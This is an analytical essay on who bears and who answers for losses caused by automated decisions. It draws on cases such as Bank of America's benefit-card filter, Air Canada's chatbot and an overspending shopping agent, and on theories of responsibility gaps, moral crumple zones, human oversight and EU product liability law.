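A customer whose shopping agent overspends may have to bear the loss, even though she set a limit and never chose the ticket. Similarly, most people in the earlier cases bore the loss first and then had to find someone to answer for it.

| Case | Who set the rule | What the machine did | Who could intervene | Who first bore the loss | Who finally answered |
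|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alain Job's withdrawals | Halifax and the card industry | Approved eight withdrawals and logged them as chip transactions | Halifax staff, the ombudsman, a judge | Job | Halifax defended its refusal in court, but Job bore the loss |
| Bank of America's benefit cards | The bank's crime and security teams | Refused claims and froze accounts | Bank staff, if the cardholder could reach them | Cardholders | The bank, through repayments and $225 million in penalties |
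| Online orders | The shop's managers | Scored orders and decided most of them | Analysts, for orders in the review band | The shop for missed fraud; the customer for a mistaken refusal | The shop for missed fraud; nobody clearly for a mistaken refusal |
| CK's phone contract | D&B for the score; the phone company for its use | Assessed her as a poor credit risk | Staff at either company, each for their own part | CK | D&B, which had to explain its assessment |
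| A clinic's blocked reminders | The phone company and its analytics supplier | Blocked or labelled the calls | The phone company, after a complaint | The clinic and the patient | The phone company must handle complaints, but the law may protect it from liability |
| Copenhagen's emergency calls | The emergency service and its supplier | Warned of possible cardiac arrests | The dispatcher | The patient | Untested |
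| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada | Gave the wrong deadline | Staff, but only after the chat | Jake Moffatt | Air Canada |
| A $520 ticket with a $500 limit | The customer for the limit; the developer for the agent's design | Bought the ticket | The customer, if the agent asked her; the bank, if the card had a limit | The customer | Probably the customer, under American payment law |

The clinic and the concert ticket are illustrations. Nate is not in the table because the charges against its founder are unproven and concern investors' losses.

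The online shop is the only organisation in the table that immediately loses money when its own system makes the common mistake of missing a fraud, so it has a good reason to pay analysts. It has less reason to worry about refusing an honest customer, because someone else bears most of the harm.

### Many contributors to one harm

Scholars discussed the problem of many hands in government before they applied it to software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual solutions, which rely on an official's place in the hierarchy or on the responsibility of the whole group, and preferred to examine what each person did.

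Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies two tests to each person. The first is whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome. The second is whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion, which can excuse them. He then limits the excuses:

- "Someone else would have done it" fails, because everyone involved could say the same and nobody would be responsible.
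- Ignorance fails if it was deliberate or negligent. A manager need not have foreseen the particular mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.
- "I had no choice" usually means that all the options were bad. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he is still responsible for choosing between them.

The people who approved Bank of America's filter do badly on these tests. They helped to cause the refusals, and they should have known that some honest claims would match the filter's indicators. The surge in claims limited their options, as the storm limited the captain's, but nothing comparable forced them to take back refunds already made.

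The regulators penalised the bank and named no individuals. Thompson thinks that holding only an organisation responsible treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. He also accepts that the damage can be greater than the individuals could fairly answer for, even together. He proposes giving particular people the job of monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its faults, so that they can be blamed for the next failure if they neglect that job.

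These overseers need to be independent and know the organisation well, and Thompson admits that the two requirements can conflict. For example, the Copenhagen researchers who worked for the emergency service knew it well but were not independent of it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates all four for machine learning.

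| Barrier | How it works | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the people who made the decision | The representative who promised Lindsay McClure an investigation presumably had no part in designing the filter |
| "Bugs" | People treat software errors as a natural hazard that nobody could prevent | Verizon's defence that its analytics made mistakes, "albeit infrequently" |
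| The computer as scapegoat | Once people have blamed the computer, they look less closely at what humans did | Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot |
| Ownership without liability | Companies own and sell software but use contract terms to disclaim responsibility for it | Perplexity's terms, which Amazon said disclaimed responsibility for data security |

Machine learning makes the second excuse more plausible. A model that learns from examples will make some mistakes even when its developers have done everything well, so they can describe any single mistake as expected. But the number of mistakes is not inevitable. Phone companies choose how suspicious a call must look before they block it, and that choice affects how many legitimate calls they stop.

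Learned models also involve more people. A company may adapt a general model that another company trained, and each can say that the other should have checked whether the model suited the purpose. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. CK's case supports this view, because two companies contributed to the decision to refuse her and the courts could still identify the one that knew how the assessment worked.

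### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by a programmer who became a philosopher. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as specified and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
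3. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither of them could predict.
4. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly responsible for what it does.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can show that the system reduces waiting times overall but could not have predicted that particular delay. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve.

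Matthias exempted programs made of explicit rules from this argument, because people can inspect and correct the rules, and the programmer can rightly answer for the program's behaviour. By his account, then, Bank of America's filter created no gap, and neither did Halifax's systems, as far as the evidence in Job's case shows. Records were missing, but nobody suggested that the software had learned something unexpected.

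The Copenhagen software is a better candidate, because it learned from past calls and gave no reasons for its alerts. Nobody could have predicted each alert, but the trial showed how often they were false. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics don't settle who is responsible for an individual error, because they can't guarantee that a machine will avoid it. That is true, but an organisation that knows the error rate and still uses the system has accepted that such errors will happen, so it can't plead ignorance under Thompson's test.

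In another footnote, Matthias similarly concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, even if it isn't responsible for the delay. In most of the cases in the table, the decision to deploy the system is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also presents his argument as a matter of degree, in which people become less responsible as their control decreases. That version fits hybrid decisions better, because people usually keep some control.

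*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, however, argues that using an autonomous system does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze accepts that blaming a particular person can be difficult but says that developers and the organisations using a system should still take responsibility for it. Goetze compares them to parents, who may be unable to control or predict what a child does but are expected to explain, apologise and put things right. Goetze adds that owners should replace a system whose decisions can't be explained.

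This reply works well for Air Canada, which took two of the steps Goetze recommends when it admitted the mistake and promised to update the chatbot. Goetze also recommends compensation, which Moffatt needed but didn't get until after winning the case. The comparison with parents is a weaker basis for compensation, since parents are not always liable for what their children do.

Shopping agents come closest to a real gap in responsibility. A customer may give an agent a vague instruction without foreseeing the result, and the agent may then choose a poor seat because of the layout of a web page that the agent's developer never saw. Neither the customer nor the developer has done anything obviously wrong. The $520 ticket is different because the developer could have prevented the mistake.

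The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That is a problem of corporate power more than of unpredictable machines, and it fits most of these cases better.

### Workers and customers who absorb the blame

A gap in responsibility may seem to exist only because people are looking in the wrong place for someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they had little control over. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France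 Flight 447 in 2009.

The Uber safety driver in Arizona is a close match, since the driver alone was held criminally liable for the crash. The Copenhagen dispatchers could end up in a similar position if a court held them liable for ignoring an alert.

In the other cases, no employee took the blame. Bank of America's call centre staff and Halifax's investigators were not publicly punished, and Air Canada's chatbot had no operator. The customer usually bore the consequences. Job had to explain withdrawals recorded by a system he could not inspect, and McClure had to prove that she had not been in Los Angeles. Elish's idea explains their position well if it is extended from workers to customers. The subpostmasters fit both versions, because they ran branches for the Post Office and also had to pay for false shortfalls reported by its software.

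### Procedures with nobody to appeal to

Dan Davies, an author and investment bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for a procedure that separates decision-makers from the people their decisions affect. It could be a rule book, a list of best practices or a computer system. Customers complain to staff who can't change the outcome, and their complaints never reach the managers who could. This also harms the organisation, because it doesn't learn about its mistakes.

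Mr Z's blocked purchases, which the ombudsman had no power to review, are a simple example. No learning machine was involved, and the bank's policy was easy to predict.

Bank of America sent Californians with frozen accounts to an overwhelmed state agency, but made exceptions for some complaints that reached its executives. The bank always had people with the authority to restore an account, but most cardholders had no way to reach them.

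The political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability is useful for checking whether there is a sink. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain themselves to a "forum" that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose penalties. Moffatt had a tribunal that could do all this cheaply, but a clinic whose calls are blocked must first complain to the company that blocked them, which then judges its own decision.

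Davies's account fits Bank of America and the blocked calls better than Matthias's does, because the main difficulty was reaching someone with authority. It fits Job's case less well, because he reached the bank, an ombudsman and a judge, but none of them had enough evidence to establish what had happened.

### Human oversight as a safeguard and as cover

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, argues against relying on human reviewers to prevent these problems. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found two flaws in the approach. First, people are generally bad at the work the policies give them. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. Second, if reviewers can't correct the mistakes, requiring human review makes a flawed system look safe and helps an agency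 justify using it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Public votes make less sense for a private bank, but a regulator could ask for the same evidence.

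The Copenhagen trial shows why this evidence matters. The alerts produced no significant improvement, even though the dispatchers were trained and had full authority to act on them. The arrangement would still have met a policy that required only a trained dispatcher.

Poor oversight can still be better than none. In the worked example of 100,000 orders, even analysts who missed about half of the frauds they reviewed saved the shop money. A person can also consider facts that the software never received. Goetze gives the example of a student with no credit history who applies for a loan. A human adviser can learn that she is a student and offer her a suitable loan, but an automated form can't take this into account unless it includes a question about it.

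Matthias's practical objection is that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could check all of its work. This is convincing for lifts and for card payments that take less than a second, but much less so for refunds. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 188,000 claims that the CFPB attributed to people wrongly refused would have cost Bank of America about $2.5 million at $40 an hour. The bank would also have had to review an unknown number of claims that it was right to refuse. If there had been ten times as many claims in total, the cost would have been about $25 million, a ninth of the bank's penalties. Finding enough staff during a pandemic would have been difficult, but the cost would not have been prohibitive.

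Green's critique is therefore a good reason to specify what a reviewer needs. Four conditions matter most:

- **Time.** The reviewer needs long enough to examine the case. A minute may be enough for a simple online order but not for a disputed withdrawal that could cost someone their rent.
- **Information.** The reviewer needs evidence other than the score, and should know how often the software is wrong. An analyst who sees only a score can do little except agree with it or guess.
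- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to change the result. An agent who can only tell a cardholder to call a state agency is not reviewing anything.
- **Freedom from penalty.** The reviewer must not suffer for disagreeing with the software. If managers criticise analysts for every fraud they approve but never for an honest customer they refuse, the safest choice for an analyst is to refuse everything.

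Even a reviewer with all four may perform badly, so a company also needs to measure the results. It could mix past cases with known answers into the reviewer's work and compare the reviewer's decisions with the software's. If the reviewer rarely corrects the software's mistakes, the company should not present the review as a safeguard.

### Whom people blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants, in which observers tended to blame the person rather than the machine. This gives reviewers reason to fear becoming a moral crumple zone.

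Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loan applications. The mistakes included discrimination, lending people more than they could repay and, in one milder version, using the wrong file numbers. The first member was either the participant or another person. The second was an AI system or a human colleague, chosen at random. The participant was not told which member had caused the mistake, and rated the first member's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

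| Experiment | Participants | First team member | Average with an AI teammate | Average with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, judging another person | 601 across both versions | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
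| 4, judging oneself | | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. (For serious harm in the second experiment, the paper gives the average with an AI teammate as 64.59 in one place and 65.59 in another.)

People consistently gave the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. In the first experiment, however, the average was still below 50, so if 50 represents an equal split, participants put slightly more responsibility on the AI than on themselves.

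Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each team member seemed able to act. In the second experiment, it statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. Neither how much of a mind the teammate seemed to have nor feeling threatened by AI explained the result.

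The experiments have other limits. The researchers did not preregister them (publish their plans in advance). All of the stories were about bank loans, and the participants were English speakers from an online panel who had nothing to lose. Most importantly for hybrid decisions, participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so they could not blame the bank, the managers who had set up the team, or the company that supplied the AI.

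However, Nyilasy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people readily blamed AI when something went wrong, or blamed it more than a person for the same error. They suggest that those studies treated the person and the machine separately, whereas when the two work as a team, people ask who was in charge. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not directly compare the two situations.

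MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility. In one study of self-driving vehicles, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the road so they could take over. They generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of control did not significantly affect whether they intended to intervene. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, students also felt less responsible when they worked with a more accurate machine.

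Both sets of findings could be right, because one concerns blame after a mistake and the other concerns attention before it. That would be bad for workers, because an analyst might rely on a score and check an order less carefully, then take most of the blame if the score is wrong.

### Four legal remedies

A court or regulator doesn't have to follow people's intuitions about blame. It can decide in advance who must pay, prove or explain.

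| Remedy | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The company that deploys the software answers for it | The customer knows whom to claim against | The customer may have deployed the software herself, as with a shopping agent |
| The company must prove its case | It holds most of the evidence | A court may accept the company's own records as proof |
| The company must explain the decision | The customer can find and challenge errors | An explanation doesn't change the result or pay for a loss |
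| Insurance pays for the loss | Nobody has to establish fault | It may weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes |

It is usually best to start by holding the deploying company responsible. It chose the system, often sets the threshold and can negotiate with its supplier, while the customer may not know that the supplier exists. The tribunal took this approach with Air Canada, and the CMA recommends it in Britain. According to the Blog of the APA, Nissenbaum went further in the 1990s and proposed making software developers strictly liable for their products, as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be. This would help a customer with a badly designed shopping agent, but it would be harsh on a developer whose model was sound and whose client set an absurd threshold.

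The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish what happened. Halifax had the burden in Job's case and still won without its most useful records. Job would have been better protected by a rule that a company loses if it fails to keep the evidence after a customer complains.

Explanations work best alongside one of the other remedies. CK won a right to an explanation but not to a phone contract or compensation. An explanation would have been almost useless to Moffatt, because he already knew what was wrong and only wanted his money.

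Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Both methods suit small, frequent losses. Suppose a customer makes 40 purchases a year through an agent, 1% of them go wrong and each mistake costs her $50. Her expected loss is 40 × 0.01 × $50, or $20 a year. The company behind the agent could include that in its fee and refund her without arguing about fault. If it pays the refunds itself, halving the error rate would save it $10 per customer a year, so it still has a reason to improve the agent. Insurance is less useful for CK or for an honest customer whose order a shop refuses, because a contract or purchase that never happened is hard to put a price on.

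### Why the EU's new product liability rules would rarely help

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes close to Nissenbaum's proposal. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

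The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or caused the damage, the court can presume this once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. These rules address the problem Job faced when Halifax would not supply documentation for its codes.

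But they cover only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Someone who suffers one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings after an injury. A purely financial loss is not enough. A European customer in Job's position could not use the directive to recover £2,100, and one in Moffatt's position could not use it to recover a fare. The refusal of CK's contract damaged neither her health nor her property. If a shopping agent overspent by €20, the customer would have no claim under the directive, but she might have one if it destroyed her family photographs.

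The Copenhagen software is the main exception, because a missed cardiac arrest can cause death. A family could still struggle to win a claim, because a dispatcher made the final decision and the patient might have died anyway. The new rules would also not apply to software put on the market before December 2026, although a substantial later modification could bring it under them. In an extreme case, a bank customer could have a claim if a frozen account caused a recognised mental illness. But it would be very difficult to prove that the illness came from a defect in the software rather than from the bank's decision to use it as designed.

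The directive leaves contract law, negligence and data protection law in place, so customers with financial losses have to rely on those. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. CK might have a better chance under the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial and other harm. She would have to show that D&B's failure to explain her score had harmed her, which would be easier if she received the explanation first.
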